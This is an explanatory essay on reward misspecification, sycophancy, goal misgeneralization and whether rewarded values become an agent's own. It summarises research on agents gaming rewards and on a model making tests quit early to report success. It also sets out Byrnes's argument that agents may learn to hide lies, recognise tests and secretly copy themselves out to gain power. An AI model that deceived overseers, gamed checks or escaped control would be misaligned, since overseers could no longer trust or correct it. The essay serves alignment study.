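Designers can also choose the right goal for a reward but measure it poorly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the example of a website meant to improve its users' well-being. Well-being is hard to measure, so engineers use clicks or viewing time as a proxy. The paper cites work arguing that YouTube overemphasised viewing time and made its users less satisfied. Engineers can check the proxy by surveying some users, though surveys are slower and more expensive than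 counting clicks.

Published rewards for self-driving cars often have the wrong weights. Knox compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its trip and then crashes. Everybody would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions that allow the comparison give the crash a higher score. For example, if a car gets 1 point for each stretch of road and loses 1 point for crashing, it earns 3 points by driving four stretches and then crashing, and nothing by staying parked.

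One of the other two reward functions gives 1 point for crossing an intersection and subtracts 10 for a collision. Ignoring a small penalty per step, a car that crashes in one of every 11 attempts breaks even, since ten successes cancel one crash. At any lower risk, driving scores higher than staying parked. Knox converts such break-even points into kilometres per collision and compares them with the records of human drivers, including drunk teenagers. This check doesn't require training an agent, and a designer could check a moral reward the same way by calculating how many deliveries would make up for one person pushed into the river.

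A reward can also leave out some of the people the agent affects. Pan and colleagues imagine a city that measures traffic speed only on its highways because measuring it everywhere costs too much. A controller that learns from this measure may push congestion onto the residents of local streets. Changing the weights of the reward's terms would not help, because none of them covers these streets.

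Finally, a reward may express only some people's values. In one experiment by Pan and colleagues, an agent gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient and was rewarded according to a medical measure of health risk. Larger agents reduced this risk further but used more insulin. At $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, their treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the view of a poorer patient who wants the cheapest treatment, but a patient with good insurance would probably consider it an improvement.

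Rewards learned from ratings can hide such disagreements. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer blunt advice and 40% always prefer gentle advice. A standard reward model gives blunt advice a slightly higher score, just as it would if every rater had a weak preference for bluntness and chose it 60% of the time. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites a result that when raters differ in ways the data doesn't record, this kind of training implicitly combines their preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. Designers could record which group each rating came from and learn a separate score for each group, but they would still have to decide which score to use.

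### More capable agents and faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues mainly asked whether a faulty reward does more harm when the agent is more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. They then scored the agents by what they considered the true reward. The largest neural networks were 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the task.

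| Task | Fault in the reward | Larger agents did worse | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for accelerating too small | no | no |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of travel time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | yes | yes |
| Epidemic policy | Too little weight on health | no | no |
| Epidemic policy | Political cost left out | yes | yes |
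| Video game | Too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Video game | Penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | Health risk in place of the patient's costs | yes | no |

In the traffic task where the reward is average speed, the agent controls some of the cars that join a highway from a ramp. Smaller agents merged, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the highway and could now drive faster, but the average travel time also rose because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

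In four of the nine cases, the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain size. A designer who had tested only agents slightly below that size would have had little warning. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends is not enough to catch such failures.

Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. When the reward in the video game put too little weight on smooth movement, larger agents did no worse than smaller ones, but training an agent for longer first raised and then lowered its true reward. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward.

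In most of the cases, the faulty reward was positively correlated with the true one across runs of the same agent, and in some of these the agent still exploited the fault. Two rewards that correlate well in ordinary behaviour may therefore still disagree about unusual behaviour that a stronger agent may discover.

The evidence is strongest for the traffic tasks. Pan and colleagues chose the faults themselves, so we cannot infer from five failures out of nine how often real rewards fail. In the epidemic task, the true reward is also debatable. The larger agent imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because early restrictions may be unpopular, but some people would call it good policy.

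They also tried to detect failures automatically by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three main detectors did poorly on at least one fault. On the epidemic task, the best detector gave a bad agent a higher suspicion score than a good one 88% of the time. When the traffic reward measured speed only near the merge, the same detector did so only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

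More recent work has found similar faults in standard benchmark rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines simulated humanoid robots that learned to walk or crawl. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, and the two raters, who also wrote the paper, judged all nine unnatural. Some robots flailed wildly. The study did not test whether such behaviour appears suddenly as agents become more capable, so the evidence for the sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues reported is still limited to their four cases.

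### Designing rewards by trial and error

Designers usually look for faults in a reward by training an agent, watching it and changing the reward until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight groups of researchers who described their design process.

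Booth and colleagues studied this practice in a small simulation. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. It becomes hungry again whenever it stops eating, and it can't eat while thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

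Booth and colleagues first compared 5,196 such rewards. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the learning algorithm, different rewards did best, and the rankings under different settings were almost unrelated. A reward's success in one set-up may therefore depend on that set-up. They call a reward overfit if it beats an alternative in the set-ups where the designer tested it but does worse than that alternative across a wider range of set-ups.

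They then asked 30 experts to choose a reward and a learning algorithm, and 68% overfit their rewards. One expert tried a reward that scored 138,092 with a certain algorithm, but chose another reward that scored only 1,031 with the same algorithm.

More seriously, 53% submitted rewards that failed to describe the task, so that even an agent that maximised the reward would do it badly. One participant explained that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and gave this 1 point. Being only hungry got 0.3, being only thirsty −0.35, and being both −1. This sounds reasonable, but suppose the food is 15 steps from the water, as in the harder version of the task. A rough calculation gives the following rewards for one trip from the water to the food and back:

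- walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty: 15 × 0.3 = 4.5
- eating for about ten steps, until thirst returns: 10 × 1 = 10
- walking back, hungry and thirsty: 15 × (−1) = −15

The trip takes 40 steps and earns −0.5 points. Staying at the water and drinking for 40 steps earns 40 × 0.3 = 12, so an agent with this reward does better to stay there and go hungry. (The calculation ignores the risk of becoming thirsty on the way to the food, which makes the trip even less attractive.)

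According to Knox, 83% of the experts designed rewards by ranking situations from best to worst. They overlooked that the agent adds up its rewards over time. The same mistake is easy to make with a moral reward. If a companion robot gets a point for every minute it spends comforting someone who is sad, it gets more points the longer the person stays sad.

Knox recommends rewards whose total has a plain meaning, such as the number of minutes until the goal or the probability of winning. He also suggests listing some possible outcomes, ranking them, and checking that their returns are in the same order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward's ranking matches a person's. The metric may mislead the designer if people's stated preferences differ from what they believe.

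A designer may also be wrong about what the agent can do. Someone who believes a delivery robot can't leave the path, for example, won't think of penalising it for driving through a flower bed. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) treats such false beliefs as a cause of misspecification and uses them to choose questions that could reveal what the designer wanted.

Another remedy is for the agent to treat its reward as uncertain. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, to be interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot only in summer, and the reward doesn't mention ice. Many possible true rewards would explain why the written one seemed adequate in summer, and some of them include a large penalty for driving on ice, so a cautious robot would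 avoid it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their method can reduce side effects and reward hacking. But the method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the situations the designer considered, so it can't correct a principle that is wrong in those situations. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider also may not be much use.

A program can also look for situations that expose a bad reward and show them to the designer. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), this worked better than choosing situations at random or choosing those that looked difficult. One of the most useful situations was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the self-driving car crashed. However, the designers in this test were simulated, and their answers came from a known correct reward. Real designers may not recognise a moral failure, or may disagree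 about whether something is one.

Language models can now design rewards by trial and error. They write several candidate rewards as code, train an agent on each, and use the results to revise the best one. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six of these methods and finds that agents can score highly and still behave badly. In one task, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the test's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

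A human audit might not catch this, because force is hard to see on video. The two raters' judgements of whether a robot had completed its task correlated strongly with the test score for simple manipulation tasks (0.78), but only weakly for tasks such as caring for people (0.36). The raters also agreed less about whether behaviour was natural (0.54) than about whether it completed the task (0.83). The paper recommends that a language model that judges videos also receive measurements such as speed when they matter. For a care robot, the force on the patient would be an obvious measurement to give both the model and human auditors.

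### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, which score things like correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added another, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

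A model from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a small change in the mix could have a large effect. It divides a reward into a true part and a spurious part:

reward = α × acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 for acceptability and 0 for flattery, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 for acceptability and 1 for flattery. At α = 0.8, the honest answer gets a reward of 0.64 and the flattering one 0.60. At α = 0.7, the honest answer gets 0.56 and the flattering one 0.65, so training favours flattery. The paper also constructs a case in which training on such a reward makes acceptable answers rarer, even though the reward had seemed to predict acceptability.

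OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. None of them measured sycophancy, and the general tests of behaviour looked good. A small trial with users also went well, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give flattery higher ratings, these trials will favour a flattering model. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial seemed to like it.

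This is good evidence that a company can train a widely used model on user approval, test it and still release a sycophantic version, but weaker evidence that the approval signal caused the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". OpenAI does not report retraining the model without the new signal, which would be needed to separate its effect from those of the other changes.

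Bad behaviour alone does not show that the reward was wrong. The agent may have failed to learn the best policy, or it may have learned the wrong aim from a correct reward. One can test the reward directly by calculating how it scores good and bad behaviour. If good behaviour scores far higher, the reward is less likely to be at fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* applied this test to the humanoid robots, using hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place. These policies earned about as much reward as the learned ones, so the learning could not be the only problem.

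OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, and give more weight to expert testers and to users' long-term satisfaction. These steps address the failure it described, but neither account includes evidence of how well they work. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, though people can stay satisfied with advice that harms them or others.

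Gupta and colleagues' automatic weighting could have lowered the approval signal's weight only if the main reward had penalized flattery.

### Language models as judges of empathy and morality

Instead of waiting for users' reactions, designers can use a language model's judgements as the reward, as Constitutional AI does. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, used this approach to make language models more empathetic. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives three scores for empathy, which they convert to a scale from 0 to 1:

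- understanding: whether the model's written analysis identifies the user's feelings and their causes
- expression: whether the answer conveys this understanding warmly and naturally
- reception: whether the user would feel supported

Wang and colleagues combine the scores with a harmonic mean:

empathy reward = 3 / (1/understanding + 1/expression + 1/reception)

The harmonic mean keeps high scores from making up for a low one. If two scores are 1 and the third is 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.75, but the harmonic mean is 3/(1 + 1 + 4) = 0.5. A model therefore can't earn a high reward with warm phrases if the judge thinks it has misunderstood the user.

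The judge also gives a fourth score, as a bystander, for whether the answer is clear, accurate and free of repetition and flattery. The total reward subtracts a penalty for a low bystander score and another for length:

total reward = empathy reward − 0.5 × (1 − bystander score) − 0.001 × tokens above 768

The length penalty applies only above 768 tokens, which is more than 500 words of English, so it prevents extremely long answers but not padding in shorter ones. An answer of 1,000 tokens loses 0.232 points. In one published example, a mother writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful. The trained model's reply is more than twice as long as the original model's.

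The bystander penalty appears to help. When it was weak or absent, the model learned to fawn. On EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, removing the penalty raised the warmth score from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20 but lowered the overall score from 66.6 to 64.9 out of 100, compared with 60.1 for the original model. Removing any of the three empathy scores also lowered the overall result, and removing the one for understanding lowered it most. These results support using several reward terms, but a language model scores the test and may make some of the same errors as the training judge.

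The same judge gives all three scores, so the harmonic mean can't correct errors that affect all of them. If the judge overrates flattery and gives a flattering answer 1 instead of 0.5 on each score, the harmonic mean also rises from 0.5 to 1. The criteria may also introduce errors. For understanding, an analysis that correctly identifies only what the user said gets 3 points out of 5, while one that finds deeper or hidden feelings can get more. The criteria penalise attributing feelings to the user without any basis in the text, but they still create an incentive to look for hidden distress. The model's reply to the mother calls such moments "a little bittersweet", although she had said only that the house was peaceful.

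Wang and colleagues also asked 68 people to compare answers. On conversations from the training dataset, people preferred Wang and colleagues' model to the original 62.5% of the time. They were evenly divided on whether it was more empathetic than a model trained with a general-purpose reward model. On harder scenarios, they preferred Wang and colleagues' model to the general-purpose one 67% of the time for empathy and 72% for handling the situation. The margins of error are about 10 percentage points.

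This is better evidence than another language model's opinion, but it doesn't show that the judge's scores match human ratings of the same answers. The participants read single replies to other people's problems, so the study can't show whether the model helps people in distress over a longer conversation. People can also approve of answers that are bad for them, as the GPT-4o update showed. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic.

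Another problem is that a judge of morality may change its verdict when the wording changes. Libert and colleagues tested nine recent models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial plant where a chemical leak is developing. Its instructions tell it to wait for legal review, but acting immediately might prevent a spill. The researchers wrote five versions of each situation with the same facts and ran each version 100 times. At the same level of severity, rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model was consistent across all three jobs.

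These models were choosing their own actions, not grading others, and a judge with detailed criteria may be more consistent. But if a judge's scores also depend this much on wording, a model could earn more reward by changing its phrasing without behaving any better. A designer could check for this by having the judge score several rewordings of the same answer. Detecting a bias that stays the same in every wording, such as a preference for one culture's manners, would also require people from the groups concerned to rate some of the answers. They should rate answers from both the original and the trained model, because training makes the answers that the judge overrates more common.

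## Whether the rewarded value becomes the agent's own

Even a reward that correctly represents the value can teach an agent the wrong thing. Suppose the delivery robot loses a point for every push, a camera records every push in training, and the robot stops pushing people. It may have learned to avoid harming people, to avoid pushes that the camera can see, or, if everyone in the simulation wore a yellow jacket, to keep away from yellow jackets. Robots with any of these aims would earn the same reward in training but behave differently if the camera broke or somebody crossed the bridge in a blue coat.

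A shopkeeper may give correct change because she cares about honesty or because honesty has been good for business, and her customers can't tell which until she has a chance to gain by cheating them. The same problem arises with an agent trained on rewards. If its values are the aims that best explain its choices, a rewarded value has become its own to the extent that the value still explains those choices when the reward stops, when acting on it means giving up something else, or when the situation is new.

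### Goal misgeneralization

An agent trained on a correct reward can competently pursue a different goal in new situations. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The classic demonstration, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in 2022, used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level from left to right. The agents earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin in test levels, the agents often ran past it to the end.

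The agents kept their skill and still got past the obstacles. The reward was also correctly specified, since it was given for the coin and not for reaching the end. But in training, an agent that ran to the end always got the coin too, so both aims earned the same reward. Putting the coin elsewhere in a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

This remedy requires the designer to know what to vary. With a moral reward, many things may accompany good conduct in training, such as the presence of an observer, the wording of a question or the kind of person affected. Tennant and colleagues may have exposed a failure of this kind when they swapped the labels, unless their models could not use the payoff table.

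### Turner on what reward does

The CoinRun agents learned from reward without making it their goal. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should generally expect this. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He thinks training is unlikely to produce an agent that cares mainly about reward.

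Turner's argument starts from the idea that reward "chisels" habits of thought into the agent. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment, the robot's network is processing rubbish and bins, so the algorithm strengthens whatever connects seeing rubbish with picking it up. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because they didn't lead to the action.

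Later, the robot may become clever enough to realise it could press the button itself. Turner thinks it would have little reason to, because it has come to care about putting rubbish away. Pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead, so less rubbish would end up in the bin. He suggests that people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason.

Turner argues that training need not produce agents that aim to maximise reward, although textbooks often describe them that way. Some algorithms have been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest return, but he says the proofs require conditions that fail in the real world. For example, an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. He also argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that aim for it. Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, yet people do not care about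 that above everything else. And if the goal in a maze is the only red object there, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

Turner concludes that designers should stop looking for a reward that would be safe to maximise and ask what habits of thought a given reward will build. This only partly reassures someone designing a moral reward, because the robot won't necessarily end up caring about its score, but it won't necessarily end up caring about people either. Turner asks why an early agent working in a blue room would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. The CoinRun agents did pick up an incidental feature of this kind.

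Turner does expect intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, though not mainly. A note he added in 2023 restricts the essay to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO, without planning ahead with a model of the world. He also had not analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. That omission matters now because such a model has already read about reward, so thoughts about getting a high score can contribute to a rewarded answer and be strengthened with it. Turner has since accepted this point, though he still doubts that ordinary training will produce reward optimizers.

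The writer Gwern, cited in the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, disputes the claim more broadly, holding that reward is the target for a wide range of algorithms. One reason to doubt Turner's restriction is that a simple training method can produce a network that itself plans. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) points to evidence of this in agents with a memory. The training algorithm in the paper's own experiment only looks back at past rewards, but the paper notes that the network may still learn to look ahead.

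Part of the disagreement is about what the word "reward" refers to. De Font Reaulx describes how people expect reward to be both a simple signal that drives learning and what the agent basically values. Turner argues that a signal can drive learning without being what the agent basically values. This seems right, and the CoinRun agents illustrate it. Turner also makes a separate prediction about what capable agents will care about, which his essay supports with examples and analogies, not experiments.

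Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, observes that the same argument supports several rival predictions about an AI's motives. An AI might seek reward for its own sake, follow a mixture of context-dependent habits, or have some almost arbitrary long-term goal. Each of these motives could produce behaviour that training rewards, so rewarded behaviour alone can't show which one the AI has. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking, but warns that similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

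### Byrnes on punishing lies

A designer who wants an honest agent might penalise it for lying, but the penalty applies only when a person or program detects the lie. Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that to a learner, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for getting caught lying. He expects a sufficiently capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying.

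Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose a successful lie helps the agent with its task and earns it 1 point, and a detected lie costs it 10. If p is the probability of detection and the agent keeps the point either way, the expected reward for lying is

1 − 10p

When the chance of detection, p, is 0.5, a lie loses 4 points on average, and when p is 0.05 it gains half a point. An agent that can estimate p therefore does best by lying whenever p is below 0.1. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers this threshold to 0.01 but does not remove it. If the designer finds some of the missed lies and penalises similar ones, the agent can learn more about which lies get detected.

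Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside, meaning the agent's actions and the state of the world. Almost all the moral rewards in the experiments so far are behaviorist, including a language model's grades for another model's written answers. He predicts that an advanced agent trained on such rewards would secretly copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power if it were sure of getting away with it, because a powerful copy outside the laboratory would help with almost any goal. This part of his argument doesn't conflict with Turner's, because even an agent that wants only to write a good scientific paper could use a copy of itself to hire assistants and buy computing time.

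The prediction is mainly about AI that does not yet exist, which would plan and learn the way Byrnes thinks the human brain does. He thinks it would also apply to language models if most of their ability came from reinforcement learning instead of pretraining.

One could test an agent with fake opportunities to misbehave and penalise it for taking them. Byrnes recommends this as a check but doesn't expect it to change what the agent wants. A prisoner who has been punished several times for trying to escape still wants freedom, and he would leave if a riot left the gates open and unguarded. The punishments taught him which attempts fail. An agent penalised in these tests could likewise learn to recognise them.

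Byrnes also does not expect agents to choose "follow the rules" over "follow the rules unless nobody will notice" just because it is simpler. Reinforcement learning programs already learn exceptions when doing so increases their reward. In *Pac-Man*, for example, a program can learn to avoid ghosts except when they turn blue.

One objection is that companies already train language models on human ratings, and the models do not try to seize power. Byrnes attributes this partly to the weakness of such training, which mainly makes a model's existing abilities more polite and relevant. It also usually rewards short-term results, which limits the benefit of long-term schemes. He is more worried about training on tasks with automatically checked answers, because models trained this way have already lied and cheated.

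One critic in the comments on his post argues that a plan to gain power would be rewarded only if it succeeded within the period that training covers, which is currently short. Byrnes replies that people can plan much further ahead than they have lived, and gives the example of his ten-year-old son, who has a thirty-year career plan. The same critic points out that the programs overseeing an agent need not catch everything, as long as the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes accepted this as a valid objection to part of his argument and revised the post, but he still thinks that imperfect oversight would leave the agent wanting to escape.

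That reply is less convincing when detection is nearly perfect. If the agent almost never gets away with a lie in training, honesty and fear of detection both fit its experience, and the reward does little to favour fear. Byrnes's argument shows that the reward can't rule out fear of detection as the motive, but how often agents would acquire that motive is an empirical question.

Another commenter suggests penalizing unfamiliar situations by subtracting, say, five times the uncertainty from the estimated reward. A familiar act with an estimated reward of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.2 would then score 2, while a strange scheme with an estimate of 8 and an uncertainty of 2 would score −2. If the agent could investigate the scheme safely, the uncertainty would shrink and a good plan would become acceptable. The penalty would make errors in the reward harder to exploit, but only if the uncertainty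 is estimated well. It would not prevent the agent from being rewarded for a well-hidden lie if the estimated reward was wrongly high and the uncertainty low.

### Human sympathy as a model

Most people would not steal from a friend even if they were certain that nobody would find out. Byrnes takes this as evidence that some reward functions avoid the problem. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sketches how this might work. It divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, learns during a person's life. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger and pain avoidance, and plays roughly the role of the reward function. Byrnes thinks innate drives also underlie compassion, friendship and the sense of fairness.

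Byrnes thinks these social drives respond to a person's thoughts as well as to their surroundings. His post *Social drives 1* explains this with a spider. If the brain produced an unpleasant signal only when a spider was in view, closing one's eyes would work as well as getting away from it. The signal therefore has to continue while the person believes a spider is nearby, even if they can't see it. In the same way, the thought of a friend suffering is unpleasant even when the friend is far away. Byrnes calls this a sympathy reward. He proposes a similar reward for approval, in which people imagine how somebody they admire would react to what they are doing and immediately feel pride or shame, whether or not anyone is watching.

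A reward of this kind could make lying unpleasant to the liar even when the lie succeeds. To build one for an AI, designers would need to detect the intention to deceive using interpretability, a set of techniques for reading a network's internal activity, and make this detection part of the reward function.

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that sympathy doesn't need its own drive, because empathy arises naturally when a brain learns to predict its own rewards. A child who has learned that falling hurts, for example, would also react when someone else falls, because the two situations are similar. If Millidge is right, designers might get some empathy without planning for it. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes replies that the brain easily learns to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta cheese.

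Mohamed and colleagues' agents in the river game fit Byrnes's view better. They could estimate others' rewards, but they didn't care about them until the researchers built the estimates into the learning process. But this is weak evidence about brains, because the agents were far simpler and estimated the rewards in a separate step.

A commenter on Byrnes's post about scheming notes that his argument also counts against his own proposal, because if a detector detects the AI's intentions imperfectly, training can teach the AI to hide them, just as it can teach the AI to hide a lie from a human supervisor. Byrnes partly agrees. He also counts curiosity as a reward that depends on more than outward behaviour, and says it makes an agent harder to align. Basing rewards on internal states is therefore not enough to align an agent, since the result also depends on which states the reward responds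 to.

Humans are also an imperfect model, because psychopaths appear to lack much of this sympathy and other people can suspend it towards groups they despise. Byrnes concedes that he has not explained in detail how human social drives avoid the failure he predicts. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, and nobody has shown that a reward based on it would make a capable AI honest.

### When the caregiver leaves

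Children also learn values from the praise and blame of the people who raise them, and much of what they learn this way persists after their parents are gone. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) tested a possible explanation with simulated agents.

Their agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid with a green square and some obstacles, which change position between episodes. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward. While a simulated caregiver is present, the agent gets 0.4 points for reaching the green square, so even a walk of eight squares is worthwhile. When the caregiver leaves, this reward stops.

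An ordinary agent learned to reach the square, but its performance quickly dropped to zero after the caregiver left at 6,000 episodes. Its remaining reward encouraged this, because every step forward now brought only a penalty. The agent was still learning, so it unlearned the habit. If its learning had stopped when the caregiver left, it would have kept the habit but could not have learned anything new.

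The second agent also trained a separate network to predict the caregiver's reward from the situation and the action. After the caregiver left, the prediction took the place of the missing reward:

total reward = extrinsic reward + caregiver's reward if present, or predicted reward if absent

This agent went on reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed. The internal reward also helped in new situations. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then let them practise on grids with five, using only the internal reward. These agents did significantly better than agents that had stopped learning after the first stage, and did not differ significantly from agents that still had the caregiver's reward. The study used only ten training runs per condition, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed.

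The researchers suggest that reward prediction generalises more easily than a policy. A policy must produce a whole sequence of correct moves, while the internal reward only has to detect a good move when it occurs. In this experiment, it mostly had to detect arrival at a green square, which is much simpler than detecting a betrayal or an unfair offer.

When the predictor had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent exploited the predictor's errors. After the caregiver left, the agent found loops of movement that the predictor wrongly scored as good, so its internal reward rose while it reached the green square less and less often. An observer who saw only the internal reward would have thought the agent was getting better at following the caregiver's values. The real reward could correct such errors while the caregiver was present, but nothing corrected them afterwards.

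In another experiment, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second player reached the green square. A boulder blocked this player's path, and the agent could move it. The ordinary agent stopped helping after the caregiver left, while the agent with the internal reward kept helping on new grids.

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call this internalizing a prosocial value. If the agent's internal reward has copied the caregiver's reward correctly, it depends on the other player's success. But helping always required moving the boulder, so the agent might also have learned to value moving boulders for its own sake. One could test this by adding grids where moving the boulder would not help. The researchers acknowledge that a caregiver who rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, which might seem more natural, would teach it to value that action.

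These results suggest that a rewarded habit is fragile if the agent keeps learning from other rewards, and that an internal copy of the reward can protect it. The copy is still a reward, so Turner's and Byrnes's questions about what the agent comes to care about also apply to it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner compare the copy to the models of human ratings that companies use to train language models, and such a model can have much larger gaps than one trained on a green square.

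### Raising the price of good conduct

Mao and colleagues propose testing an agent's motives by making good conduct harder. They begin with someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the date moves elsewhere and the volunteer stops coming, that suggests the date was the motive. A second volunteer who keeps coming even when the shifts get longer seems to care more about the work.

Psychologists use similar methods with animals. In one, each reward requires more lever presses than the last, for example 2, 4, 8 and then 16. The point at which the animal gives up measures how much it wants the reward. Another method tests whether an action is deliberate or a habit by making the reward worthless. The animal stops if the action was deliberate and carries on if it was a habit.

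In the test by Mao and colleagues, a tall agent and a short agent collect fruit. The tall agent can reach fruit on trees and shrubs and can eat any of it, but cannot tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can eat only yellow fruit, cannot reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick fruit from a shrub. The researchers count it as helping when the short agent fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks it and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

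A desert without fruit separates the red fruit from the yellow. The wider the desert, the more time the tall agent loses by crossing it to help. The width varied from 0 to 15 squares in training and went up to 20 in the tests, so some crossings were longer than any the agent had faced before. The agent's network did not change during the tests, but its memory let it adjust to each new situation.

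Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents with the guilt term from Hughes and colleagues' formula, which subtracts points when the agent is ahead of its partner. They gave the guilt coefficient β a different value for each agent:

| Agent | β | Helping as the desert widened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | helped the most throughout |
| B | 0.5 | helped less than A |
| C | 0.25 | stopped as soon as helping became costly |

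Agent A may appear to care most about its partner only because it is insensitive to how demanding any activity is. An agent that had learned to cross the desert out of habit would also carry on as the desert widened, without any concern for its partner. To exclude such false positives, Mao and colleagues require a second test with a morally neutral activity. An agent that cares about its partner would be expected to give up the neutral activity when it becomes too demanding, but to continue helping when that is equally demanding.

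They did not run this second test, and say they cannot yet draw any conclusion about the agents' moral cognition. They also think the tall agents would be unlikely to change their behaviour if the short agent were removed entirely, in which case they would still perform some of the helping actions with nobody there to help.

In the neutral test, the neutral activity and helping should earn about the same reward when neither requires the agent to give anything up. If the neutral activity earns less, the agent may drop it sooner for that reason alone. The width of the desert may also be an imperfect measure of what the agent gives up, because the tall agent can eat yellow fruit and could avoid many of the crossings by staying on the yellow side.

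Even with a good neutral comparison, the test would measure a motive's strength more directly than its source. If the tall agent is 10 points ahead, it loses 7.5 points at β = 0.75 and 2.5 points at β = 0.25, so a longer walk to reduce the gap is worthwhile at the higher coefficient. An agent that cared only about this total reward would therefore behave much as agents A, B and C did. Similarly, an agent that is honest because it fears a heavy penalty will give up a lot to stay honest. To distinguish it from an agent that values honesty, the test would also have to vary the chance of detection.

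The test could also underrate an agent with good values. Someone who cares equally about both players should stop crossing the desert once the tall agent loses more from the crossing than the short one gains, so the most persistent helper is not always the best one.

### When cheating spreads

In language models, the same rewarded act can lead to different values depending on how the training describes it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported evidence for this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the testing program quit early and report success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on real tasks where these tricks worked.

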